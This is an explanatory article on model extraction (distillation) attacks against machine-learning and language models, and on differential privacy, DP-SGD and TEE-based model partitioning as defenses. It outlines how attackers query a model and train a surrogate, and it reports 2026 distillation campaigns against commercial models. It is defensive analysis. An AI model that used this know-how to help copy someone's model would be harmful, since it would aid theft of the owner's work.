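# Differential privacy and model partitioning as defenses against model extraction, and why they are hard to add to deployed systems

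## Model extraction and the two defenses

Model extraction is the unauthorized copying of a machine-learning model. The attacker builds the copy, called a surrogate model, from the model's answers or from whatever part of its weights they can access (weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine what the model computes). Researchers also call model extraction "model stealing", and companies that sell access to language models mostly call it a "distillation attack".

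Attackers extract models because good ones are expensive to build. Building one takes data, expert labeling, a long search for suitable settings and a lot of computing time, so owners often keep the model secret and sell only its answers. But *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than a hundred papers on attacks and defenses, found that attackers can recover a close approximation of a model's behavior, and sometimes its architecture or parameters, from those answers alone.

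Most countermeasures in use try to detect suspicious customers. Detection cannot protect a model on its own, as Oliynyk and colleagues point out, because it only alerts the owner that somebody is stealing the model or already has. Differential privacy and model partitioning aim to prevent extraction. Differential privacy adds calibrated random noise so that outputs reveal little about some protected item. Partitioning keeps part of the model inside hardware that the attacker cannot read. Both appeal to people who want an argument that also covers future attacks. The usual complaint is that an operator has to plan for these defenses before training and cannot add them to a model that customers already use. How far this is true depends on the version of each defense and on what the attacker can see.

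### Querying a service, reading a device

In the first setting the model runs on the owner's servers and the attacker has black-box access, which means that he sees only the answers to his queries. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, describe the attack in three steps. The attacker writes prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, as many as his budget allows. He sends them to the target model $M$ and records the answers $M(x_i)$. Then he trains a surrogate $M'$ to give the same answers, by choosing from the models he could train the one with the smallest total mismatch:

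$$M' = \arg\min_{M'} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(M'(x_i),\, M(x_i)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss function whose value grows as the two answers diverge. This is ordinary supervised training, with the victim's answers used in place of human labels. Instead of training from scratch, the attacker can fine-tune a smaller pre-trained language model on the harvested answers.

The attacker can also choose his prompts with care. In active learning, a developer on a limited budget asks a human expert to label only the most informative examples. Oliynyk and colleagues note that an attacker can do the same with the target model in place of the expert, and so needs fewer queries. The attack's success is measured by accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is how well the surrogate does the task, which matters to a competitor who wants a product. Fidelity is how often the surrogate agrees with the target,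 mistakes included, and someone who wants to rehearse attacks on the original needs it.

In the second setting, the model runs on a device that the attacker owns, such as a phone, a camera or a server on a customer's premises. If nothing protects the model, the attacker has white-box access, meaning he can read the weights from storage or memory and copy them exactly. He can also query the device as often as he likes, because no provider is counting requests. Any defense on the device therefore has to work against an attacker who has any unprotected weights and can make unlimited queries.

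The two settings overlap because some attacks recover weights through queries. Zhao and colleagues judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters, though partial recovery of key components is possible.

### Behavior, weights and training records

An owner may want to protect the model's behavior, meaning what it can do and how it answers. An attacker can copy this behavior with a surrogate that answers the same way, even if its weights are very different. The owner may also want to protect the weights, because anyone who has them also has the behavior and can fine-tune the model, remove its safeguards or search it for weaknesses at leisure.

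Attackers can also target training records, which is a separate risk. Models memorize some of their training data, and Zhao and colleagues describe attacks that make a language model reproduce passages of it. Rare or oddly formatted items, such as email addresses and phone numbers, are especially vulnerable. A weaker attack, membership inference, reveals only whether a given record was in the training set, but that can still be damaging if the records all come from patients at a particular clinic.

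Researchers disagree on whether recovering training data counts as model extraction. Zhao and colleagues include it because the data are the source of what the model has learned. Oliynyk and colleagues list membership inference and model stealing as different attacks. The narrower usage is more helpful here because a defense can protect training records very well without making the model's behavior any harder to copy. For example, if a rival clones a bank's fraud detector, the bank loses an asset, but the customers whose transactions trained it may lose nothing. A leak of one customer's transactions harms that customer but leaves the bank with the only copy of its detector.

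### Copying campaigns in 2026

Developers have reported large-scale extraction through their own interfaces. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude models to three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of those exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

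The September figures, from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), are larger and cover campaigns since February by seven laboratories based in China. Anthropic attributes the biggest campaign to Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July and a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The operators wanted the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering, which is richer training material than the answer alone. Another laboratory, SenseTime, used transcripts that third-party vendors had collected from other people's conversations with Claude. Defenses that limit what a suspicious account can ask are poorly suited to this method, because the questions came from ordinary users.

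Other developers describe similar activity. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports one campaign of over 100,000 prompts that apparently aimed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI found 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern on July 24 and 25, from more than 4,000 users, or about four requests per user. OpenAI linked a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators worked by manipulating interactions with the models and did not break the company's encryption or compromise a database.

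The companies made these counts and attributions themselves, and they have a commercial interest in the matter. OpenAI gave no success rate for the July campaign, and Moonshot had denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* noted. The evidence is weaker still for press reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained on the output of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Those reports rest largely on unnamed sources, and IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) found no published server logs, account records or training data behind them. A count of exchanges also doesn't measure how good the resulting copy is. But if the counts are even roughly right, a defense for a popular hosted model has to work even when attackers collect tens of millions of answers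 through thousands of accounts that each look fairly innocent.

### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy (DP) in 2006 as a way to publish statistics about people without exposing any one of them. DP is a property of randomized procedures, which deliberately use chance, so the same input can produce different outputs.

Take two inputs $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one protected item: say, a hospital database with and without a particular patient. A procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

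$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The inequality must also hold with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. Any output would therefore have had nearly the same probability if the protected item had been different, so an observer can learn little about that item from the output. The pair $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ is the privacy budget. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection and, for a given procedure, more noise.

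For example, a survey program might ask a patient whether she has a certain disease, then report her true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. A "yes" is three times as likely if she has the disease (0.75) as if she does not (0.25), and a "no" is three times as likely if she does not have it. The procedure is therefore differentially private with $\varepsilon = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$ and $\delta = 0$. An observer who thought it 50% likely that she had the disease would raise that estimate to 75% after seeing a "yes", and one who started at 1% would raise it to about 3%.

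Protection is stronger if the program gives the true answer only 52.5% of the time. Then $\varepsilon$ is about 0.1, and a "yes" raises the first observer's estimate from 50% to only 52.5%. A hospital can still estimate how common the disease is by averaging over many patients, but it needs roughly a hundred times as many as before for the same precision. Every use of differential privacy involves some version of this tradeoff between privacy and precision.

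The $\delta$ term allows for a small probability that the $\varepsilon$ bound fails. A procedure that picks one record at random out of a million and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta$ equal to one in a million, yet it exposes somebody every time it runs. Practitioners therefore set $\delta$ well below one divided by the number of records.

The definition of differential privacy (DP) doesn't specify what is protected, so the same inequality can give different guarantees. Record-level DP protects a single training record and concerns the people in the data. Model-level DP protects the model itself, so the answers barely reveal which of two models produced them.

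Two properties of the definition largely determine what happens when engineers apply it to a model. The first is composition, the rule by which privacy loss adds up over repeated outputs. If the survey program asks the same patient twice, with fresh randomness each time, two "yes" reports are nine times as likely if she has the disease as if she does not, and $\varepsilon$ has doubled to about 2.2. After ten rounds the ratio can reach $3^{10}$, or 59,049, and the noise then gives her almost no protection.

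In the simplest form of the rule the $\varepsilon$ values just add. A more careful theorem gives a lower total when each single loss is small, in exchange for a slightly larger $\delta$. For $k$ outputs, each with loss $\varepsilon$, the total is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{2k \ln(1/\delta')} + k\,\varepsilon\,(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$$

where $\delta'$ is the extra failure probability. Suppose a provider added so much noise that each answer cost only $\varepsilon = 0.001$, and an attacker collected 16 million answers, the number in Anthropic's February report. Simple addition gives a total of 16,000. The better formula, with $\delta'$ at one in a million, gives about 37. That is an enormous improvement and still useless as a guarantee, because $e^{37}$ is more than $10^{16}$, and a bound that lets probabilities differ by that factor rules out almost nothing. It does not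 help to keep a separate budget for each customer if the attacker controls thousands of accounts and pools what they collect.

The other property is post-processing, which means that computing on a differentially private output does not weaken the guarantee, as long as the computation does not use the protected data again. An analyst can round the output, average it, publish it or train another model on it, and the original $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee still holds.

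Where the noise is added determines whether privacy loss grows with the number of answers. DP-SGD adds noise during training, so the finished weights are the private output. Every answer the model later gives is post-processing of those weights and adds no further privacy loss. Private prediction instead adds noise to each answer at serving time. Each answer is then a new private output, and the privacy loss accumulates across answers under composition.

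### Trusted hardware and model partitioning

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the device's owner cannot read, even with full control of the operating system. Intel's SGX and Arm's TrustZone are well-known designs. The processor keeps all other software out of the protected memory, and some designs also encrypt that memory. Many also offer remote attestation, in which the chip signs a statement of which code it has loaded, and the model's owner releases the key to the weights only after checking that statement. Limits on memory and speed often prevent the whole model from running inside the TEE. Early SGX processors reserved 128 megabytes of protected memory, while a language model with seven billion parameters at two bytes each needs 14 gigabytes. The fast graphics processors that usually run such models were also outside the protected area.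 Newer server hardware has eased both limits, but an owner who ships a model to other people's devices has to use the chips in them.

Model partitioning is the compromise, with part of the model running inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) and the rest on an open processor, usually a graphics chip. For each query, the open processor computes its layers and sends the intermediate result to the TEE, which computes its own layers and either sends the result back or returns the answer. An attacker can read the weights on the open processor and all data passing between it and the TEE, but not the weights inside the TEE. Because the attacker still receives the model's answers, partitioning can at best reduce white-box access to black-box access, which leaves the model exposed to extraction through queries, as in any hosted service.

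In the same literature, "partitioning" can also mean data partitioning, which splits the training data into separate portions and trains one model on each, so that any given record influences only one model. Data partitioning needs no special hardware and is unrelated to model partitioning.

### Where a defense can act

Retrofitting a defense means adding it to a deployed model without retraining the model. A defense can act on the training run, the architecture (the arrangement of layers that contain the weights), the serving code that receives queries and returns answers, or the hardware the model runs on.

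Once the model is deployed, changing anything about its training means paying for another training run. The architecture is nearly as fixed, because weights trained for one arrangement of layers generally do not work in another. An operator can still spread the existing layers over different machines, as long as the overall calculation stays the same. Serving code is easier to change, because a provider that hosts its own model can update the code at any time without customers having to install anything.

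Whether a provider can add a trusted execution environment (TEE) to a deployed system depends on who owns the hardware. The provider can move a hosted model onto servers with a TEE, but it cannot put one into phones it has already sold. It can send those phones an update that replaces an unprotected model file with a protected one, but anyone who copied the old file before the update still has a working model.

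The owner of a finished model cannot add noise to its training run, but can add noise to its answers with only new serving code. Partitioning requires protected hardware wherever the model runs, and some versions also require the owner to retrain at least part of the model.

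## What differential privacy protects, and why a model can still be copied

People who call a model "differentially private" nearly always mean record-level DP, which protects the people in the data. It does little for the model's owner, because the inequality compares two datasets and has no term for how well an attacker can copy the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, states in its guide to attacks on machine learning that differential privacy gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the training data, not the model.

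### A perfectly private model that anyone can copy

Suppose an analyst at a bank writes a credit-scoring formula by hand, without looking at any customer's file. An applicant gets 12 points, plus 3 for each year in the current job, minus 5 for each missed payment. Changing a customer's record doesn't affect the formula, so it has record-level DP with $\varepsilon = 0$, the best possible value. A rival can still work out all three numbers in the formula with three queries. An applicant with no years in the job and no missed payments scores 12, one year in the job raises that to 15, and one missed payment instead lowers it to 7.

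Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) made this argument in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* using the example of a training procedure that discards its data and sets every weight to zero. The resulting model is differentially private but useless, and an attacker can easily recover its weights by solving equations. The researchers also attacked ordinary linear classifiers that returned only a yes or a no, and needed 827 queries on average to produce a copy that matched the original on over 99% of test inputs. They hadn't trained those classifiers with differential privacy, but the attack doesn't depend on how the owner arrived at the weights. Training with DP-SGD changes the weights but doesn't hide them from an attacker who can query the model.

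*The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (2020) points out that when a model is trained with record-level DP, the guarantee still holds if the owner answers an unlimited number of queries or publishes the weights. This follows from the post-processing property. Publishing the weights gives every reader a perfect copy of the model, so a guarantee that still holds after publication cannot put any limit on extraction.

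The surrogate protects the training records as well as the original model does, because the attacker computes it from that model's differentially private outputs. If a hospital trains a diagnostic model with $\varepsilon = 1$ and a competitor clones it, the clone reveals no more about any patient than $\varepsilon = 1$ allows, as long as the competitor has no other access to the patients' records. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, reports that the same protection covers those explanations, but that an attacker can still extract the function of a differentially private model.

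With private prediction, privacy loss grows with every answer, so the operator has to limit the number of answers, as Demelius, Kern and Trügler (2023) explain in *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning*. This limit hinders an attacker who wants to copy the model, but the operator could impose the same limit without adding any noise. A record-level privacy budget is also a poor guide to where the limit should be, because it depends on how much one record can influence an answer, not on how many answers an attacker needs to make a good copy. For a simple model, that number may be under a thousand.

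### Stretching the guarantee to the whole dataset

Since a model gets its value from its data, an owner might try to protect all the records at once. Differential privacy does extend to groups. To get from a dataset $D$ to a dataset $D'$ that differs in $k$ records, change one record at a time. Each change can multiply the probability of an output by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so after $k$ changes

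$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\, \Pr[A(D') \in S]$$

The privacy loss for a group of $k$ records is $k\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a group of 10,000 training records, the loss is 10,000, which means no protection. The square-root saving that the better composition theorem gives for repeated outputs doesn't apply to groups. If the procedure also has a $\delta$, it can grow to $k e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a $\delta$ of one in a million, this exceeds 1 once the group reaches 13 records, so the bound no longer rules anything out for groups of that size or larger.

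The owner could instead limit the total privacy loss to 1 for the whole dataset, which means 0.0001 per record. Training on the real data would then have to produce any given model with the same probability as training on 10,000 random records, to within a factor of $e$. A model trained under this limit would learn almost nothing from the data.

Ateniese, Mancini and colleagues (2013) described the same limit in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, where they attacked classifiers to learn facts about the training set as a whole. They argued that noise during training could not stop them, because the finished classifier still has to classify that training set correctly. NIST reports that several later papers tried differential privacy against such attacks and got negative results.

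Even if the owner could protect the whole dataset, the model would remain exposed, because differential privacy protects only data, however many records the guarantee covers. The bank's hand-written formula has $\varepsilon = 0$ for all the customers together, just as it does for any one of them, and the rival still needs only three queries to copy it.

### Making the model the protected item

Tramèr and colleagues suggested applying differential privacy to the model's parameters, so that an attacker could not use an answer to tell neighboring sets of parameters apart. They left open how this would work and what privacy budget it would need.

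The definition itself is easy to write down. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of models that the attacker considers possible, and let $A(f, x)$ be the randomized answer that a service gives to query $x$ when it holds model $f$. The service has $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ model-level DP over $\mathcal{F}$ if, for every two models $f$ and $f'$ in $\mathcal{F}$, every query $x$ and every set $S$ of possible answers,

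$$\Pr[A(f, x) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[A(f', x) \in S] + \delta$$

This is the earlier inequality with models in place of datasets. Tramèr and colleagues proposed a weaker version that requires it only for pairs of models that are close together. This hides fine detail, which is all that some defenses for classifiers aim to do. But by the same group argument as before, two models that are many small steps apart can have a large total privacy loss between them, so an attacker can still roughly identify the model. The guarantee can prevent a rough copy only if it covers models that behave quite differently.

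Consider a yes/no question on which two candidates disagree, with $f$ answering yes and $f'$ answering no. Let $p$ be the probability that the service answers correctly when it holds $f$, meaning that it passes on the "yes". Let $p'$ be the probability that it passes on the "no" when it holds $f'$, in which case it wrongly answers yes with probability $1 - p'$. With $\delta = 0$, the definition requires

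$$p \le e^{\varepsilon}(1 - p') \qquad \text{and} \qquad p' \le e^{\varepsilon}(1 - p)$$

Adding the two and rearranging gives

$$\frac{p + p'}{2} \;\le\; \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

Averaged over the two models, the service can therefore be right at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ of the time. The survey program described earlier reaches this limit, giving the true answer three times in four at $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, so no other kind of noise could be more accurate at that $\varepsilon$.

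| $\varepsilon$ for one answer | Highest average share of correct answers on a disputed question |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% |

"Correct" here means only that the answer matches the one the model gave before the noise. An honest customer is paying for that answer, but when the two models disagree on a question, it also identifies the model. An attacker who starts with no idea which model he faces, and guesses according to the answer, is right exactly as often as the service is. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ he learns almost nothing, but the customer's answer is little better than a coin toss. At $\varepsilon = 3$ the service gives the correct answer 19 times out of 20, and the attacker picks the right model equally often.

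These figures are for a single answer. Suppose the operator wants to limit the total privacy loss to 3 over a thousand disputed questions. With an extra failure probability of one in a million, the more careful composition formula allows a loss of only about 0.016 per answer, which lowers the ceiling to 50.4%.

Record-level DP reduces accuracy far less than model-level DP does. Two models whose training data differ in a single record usually agree on nearly every question, so a little noise can hide the difference. A service with model-level DP could also answer exactly whenever all the candidate models agree, but a customer could get those same answers from any of the other candidates. This particular model is worth paying for because of its answers to the questions on which the candidates disagree, and those are the answers that need noise.

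### What noise did to one attack

Noise can still affect an attacker even without a guarantee. Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*, measured this effect for services that return counterfactual explanations along with their decisions. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the outcome. A rejected borrower might learn that the bank would have approved the loan if his income had been $3,000 higher. This is also very useful to an attacker, because it gives a point just across the boundary between the model's two answers. In an earlier experiment that Oksuz and colleagues review, an attacker who knew how each input feature was distributed reached about 93% agreement with a model after 1,000 such queries.

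Ezzeddine and colleagues used two small data tables. One has 20,640 rows of housing data with eight features each, and the model had to predict whether a house's price was above or below the median. The other has 14,980 brain-activity (EEG) measurements with 14 features each, and the model had to predict whether the person's eyes were open or closed. The researchers added noise at levels of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 while training the model, the separate network that generates the explanations, or both.

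Their attacker knew neither the model's architecture nor the distribution of its training data. He sent between 50 and 1,000 random queries and trained a smaller network on the predictions and explanations, by a method from Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024), *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*. The researchers then checked how often the surrogate agreed with the original on held-out data, averaging over five runs. On the housing data, the highest agreement was:

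| Noise in training the model | Noise in training the explainer | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 80% |
| none | 0.1 | 78% |
| none | 0.5 | 75% |
| none | 0.9 | 72% |
| 0.1 | none | 76% |
| 0.5 | none | 75% |
| 0.1 | yes | 70% |
| 0.5 | yes | 71% |

The defense works to some extent, and noise in both places works better than noise in one, but the gain is modest. The housing data was split at the median, so a surrogate that guessed at random would agree with the original about half the time. The best combination in the table cut the attacker's advantage over that baseline from 30 points to 20. Raising the noise in the model from 0.1 to 0.5 made hardly any difference. Agreement also tended to rise with the number of queries under every defense, and the experiment stopped at 1,000 queries, whereas the campaigns that developers reported in 2026 involved millions of exchanges.

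This protection made both the model and its explanations less useful to honest users. On the EEG data, the highest noise level lowered the model's accuracy from 0.94 to 0.85. Its recall, the share of positive cases it catches, fell from 0.90 to 0.66, so it missed about one positive case in three instead of one in ten. On the housing data, following a counterfactual had raised the model's confidence in the desired outcome by 0.488. With explainer noise at 0.9, the gain was 0.055, which would seldom be enough to change the decision.

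Ezzeddine and colleagues label their noise levels $\varepsilon$, but these are not values of the differential privacy parameter $\varepsilon$, which gets smaller as protection increases. Their noise level of 0.9 means more protection than 0.1. They report no proven $\varepsilon$ against extraction, and a conventional calculation of $\varepsilon$ from their training runs would give only a record-level figure. The 2024 paper that supplied the attack confuses record-level privacy with protection of the model. It defines differential privacy by two datasets that differ in one record, then claims that adding noise during training safeguards "the privacy of the training model itself", which the definition doesn't support.

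A simpler account of why noisy explanations help is that the noise blurs the points near the decision boundary, so each explanation is less informative. Oksuz and colleagues interpret the earlier results this way, arguing that private counterfactuals push extraction back toward the level an attacker would reach without counterfactuals. This may be worthwhile for a provider that has to explain its decisions. Other providers could turn explanations off, although attackers could still learn from the model's predictions.

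### Measuring protection by the quality of the copy

Experimenters measure agreement between surrogate and original for one attack at a time. Another line of research defines protection in terms of the attacker's error. *Information Laundering for Model Privacy* (2020) distinguishes data privacy, which hides individual values, from "model privacy", which protects a finished model that is ready to deploy. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) makes the same distinction and notes that the need to protect the model is the same whether its owner trained it on raw data or by a procedure that protects the data.

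Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, turned this idea into a formal framework. The owner holds a model $f^*$ and answers each query with $f^*(X_i) + e_i$, where $e_i$ is a deliberate error. The attacker sends $n$ queries according to a strategy $Q$ and trains a copy $\hat{f}_n$ with a learning algorithm $T$. The privacy level of the defense is

$$\mathrm{PL}_n = \inf_{Q,\,T}\; \sup_{f^*}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f^*, \hat{f}_n)\big]$$

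where $\ell$ measures how far the copy is from the original. In words, each attack gets a score equal to its average error on the model that it copies worst, and the privacy level is the score of the best attack. There are no training records in this definition and no $\varepsilon$. A separate quantity, utility loss, measures how far the perturbed answers stray from the true ones for honest users, and Wang and colleagues compare defenses only at equal utility loss.

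This lets them ask which kind of error protects a model best for a given cost to honest users. Independent noise, drawn afresh for every answer, does poorly because the attacker can average it out. Take an attacker who predicts the model's output at any point from the nearest answers he has collected. If the model has two inputs and the noise stays at a fixed strength, a hundred times as many queries cut his squared error to roughly a tenth. Adding the same constant to every answer costs honest users just as much, and the attacker's error then stops shrinking, because he learns the model plus the constant. (If he has a few true answers from elsewhere, though, he can estimate the constant and subtract it.)

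Wang and colleagues also analyzed attackers who can use any learning algorithm. Noise correlated over long stretches of answers slows these attackers more than independent noise does, but their error still tends to zero as they collect more answers.

The framework's practical test used a hate-speech detector built on a language model and trained on 159,566 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Without a defense, an attacker paying an assumed one cent per query could get 90% of the detector's performance for as little as $10. Labeling the original training data at the same price would have cost over $1,000. Randomly shuffling the detector's output probabilities, the equivalent of independent noise for a classifier, barely hindered the attacker. A new defense called Misleading Shift worked much better. It finds the most common class among the attacker's queries and pushes every answer toward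 it, and the surrogates trained on those answers assigned nearly every input to that class.

That is a stronger result than Ezzeddine and colleagues obtained, but it depends on what the attacker knows. Misleading Shift adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of one class's probability and rescales, so an attacker who works out the class and the amount can undo it exactly. The provider also has to know which queries come from the same attacker, which is hard when he spreads them over thousands of accounts. Differential privacy's bound holds even against an attacker who knows the whole procedure except for the random draws, but in model-level DP this guarantee also puts a ceiling on correct answers.

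## Training with differential privacy, step by step

DP-SGD is the standard way to give a neural network record-level DP. It protects the training records but, as explained above, doesn't prevent someone from copying the model's behavior. Most later work builds on the version that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues developed in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016).

The "SGD" in DP-SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. Each step takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, which lists how much the model's error on those examples would change if each weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and training repeats this many thousands of times. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and pull the weights far toward fitting it, which is one way a model memorizes details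 such as someone's phone number. DP-SGD limits each example's pull and adds noise to hide what remains.

### One step of the algorithm

At each step, the training software does the following:

1. It puts each of the $N$ training examples into the batch with probability $B/N$, independently of the others, so the batch has $B$ examples on average.
2. It computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for every example in the batch.
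3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length $C$. (The length, or norm, of a gradient is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.)
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds Gaussian noise to the sum: one random number per weight, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma C$.
5. It divides the result by $B$ and updates the weights with this noisy average.
6. It adds the privacy loss of the step to a running total, and training stops when the total reaches the planned budget.

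The noisy average is

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i} g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

With $C = 1$, the software divides a gradient of length 20 by 20, which keeps its direction, and leaves a gradient of length 0.5 unchanged.

Clipping is necessary because the noise has to hide the largest effect any one record could have. A raw gradient has no maximum length, and noise strong enough to cover the worst case would make the computation useless, as *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (2020) explains. After clipping, adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most $C$, so the engineer can set the noise as a multiple of $C$. If $C$ is too small, the average of the clipped gradients may point in the wrong direction, but a larger $C$ requires more noise.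 Abadi and colleagues suggest setting $C$ to the median length of the unclipped gradients.

The running total in the last step uses composition, and a crude calculation would exhaust the budget quickly. Abadi and colleagues devised a tighter calculation, the moments accountant, which uses the exact shape of Gaussian noise. For 10,000 steps with 1% of the data in each batch, $\sigma = 4$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the moments accountant gives $\varepsilon = 1.26$, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier theorem.

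They tested the method on two standard sets of small images. On handwritten digits, a network trained normally classified 98.3% correctly, and networks trained with DP-SGD reached 97% at $\varepsilon = 8$, 95% at $\varepsilon = 2$ and 90% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. On color photographs, the normal network reached about 80%, and the private ones reached 73% at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 67% at $\varepsilon = 2$, even though their lower layers had been trained on a different image collection that the researchers treated as public.

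### What changes in the training pipeline

An ordinary pipeline shuffles the data and splits it into equal batches. The privacy calculation instead assumes independent random draws, because an observer learns less about a record that may not have been in the batch. Abadi and colleagues made this assumption in their analysis but shuffled the data in practice, for efficiency. Random draws also produce batches of varying size, which are awkward to process on fast hardware. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), which announces Google's private language model, reports that the company's engineers also started with uniform batches. They later switched to random draws and padded or trimmed each batch to a fixed size.

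Memory is a bigger problem, because DP-SGD has to clip the gradient of each example separately, while ordinary training needs only the total for the batch and never has to store the individual gradients. For a model with a billion weights, at four bytes per number, one gradient takes 4 gigabytes and a thousand would take 4 terabytes. The software therefore handles a few examples at a time, clips their gradients, adds them to a running sum and updates the weights only after processing the whole batch. Many pipelines already clip the gradient of a whole batch to keep training stable, but Demelius and colleagues distinguish this from the clipping in DP-SGD, which has to limit each record's gradient separately.

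The guarantee also depends on removing duplicates. If the same record appears seven times in the training data, the group argument from the previous section applies, and an $\varepsilon$ of 2 for one copy becomes 14 for all seven. Near-copies and long documents split into several pieces cause the same problem. Leftover duplicates waste some computing time and encourage memorization in ordinary training, but with differential privacy they also make the published $\varepsilon$ too low for the person they describe.

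Engineers usually try many settings and keep the best model, but every trial on the private data reveals a little about it and uses up some of the privacy budget. Abadi and colleagues note that an owner could add up the privacy loss from all the trials, or use a theorem that gives a smaller total when only the best model matters. DP-SGD also needs more tuning than ordinary training. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, lists the clipping threshold, the noise, the learning rate (the size of each update), the batch size and even the activation function among the settings that strongly affect the result. Training for longer doesn't fix a bad choice, because each additional step on the same records uses up more of the budget.

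Libraries now handle much of this work. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes one with tools for clipping, noise, batch selection and accounting. JetBrains Research's *Differential Privacy for Hugging Face Trainers* presents another, which adds DP-SGD to a popular set of training programs in a few lines of code. It has to replace the data loading, gradient computation and optimizer, and save the privacy total with every checkpoint so that resuming an interrupted run doesn't reset the total to zero. A mistake in any of these steps can break the guarantee unnoticed, because the model still trains and works even though the stated $\varepsilon$ is wrong.

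JetBrains Research also claims that even sophisticated attacks cannot determine whether a protected example was in the training set. Its sample code sets $\varepsilon$ to 8, which allows an output to be almost 3,000 times as likely with a given example as without it. Real attacks may well be much less accurate than this limit allows, but the guarantee doesn't rule out successful ones.

### Why the batch has to be so large

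DP-SGD adds noise to every weight, so the total noise grows with the size of the model. For a model with $d$ weights, the noise in the sum has a length of about $\sigma C \sqrt{d}$, and dividing by the batch size gives the length of the noise in the average:

$$\lVert \text{noise} \rVert \approx \frac{\sigma C \sqrt{d}}{B}$$

If $\sigma = C = 1$ and the model has a billion weights, the length of the noise is about 31,600 (the square root of a billion) divided by the number of examples in a batch. With 1,000 examples, that is about 31.6. The useful part, the average of the clipped gradients, has a length of at most 1, because no clipped gradient is longer than that. With a million examples, the noise shrinks to about 0.03.

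Comparing the two lengths overstates the damage somewhat, because the noise points in a new random direction at each step and partly cancels out, while the signal keeps pointing in a similar direction. Over 100,000 steps of equal size, noise of length 31.6 adds up to about 10,000, while a signal of length 1 that always pointed in the same direction would add up to 100,000. Real signals are weaker and less steady than that, because the gradients of different examples also largely cancel each other. The partial cancellation of noise may partly explain why Abadi and colleagues could enlarge their small networks without losing accuracy, even though the total noise increased.

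In ordinary training, an engineer who can't run large batches can use small ones and take more steps, with much the same result up to a point. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain that this trade fails under differential privacy because every step adds noise. Large batches are therefore still needed, and increasing the batch size from 1,000 examples to a million takes a thousand times as much computing per step.

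With a batch a thousand times larger, the software also draws each record a thousand times as often, which weakens the privacy guarantee unless the dataset grows as well. To stay within the privacy budget, the engineer eventually has to raise $\sigma$ along with $B$, and then the noise in the average stops falling. McKenna and colleagues put the point of diminishing returns at a batch size of roughly $N\sqrt{\varepsilon/T}$, where $N$ is the number of records and $T$ is the number of steps. For a company with ten million records, an $\varepsilon$ of 2 and 100,000 steps, that is about 45,000 examples. With a billion weights, the noise would then have a length of about 0.7, even if $\sigma$ could stay at 1. More processors won't reduce it much further. The company would need more records, a weaker guarantee or fewer steps, so it has to plan the data, batch size and computing budget together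 before the run begins.

### What a private language model costs

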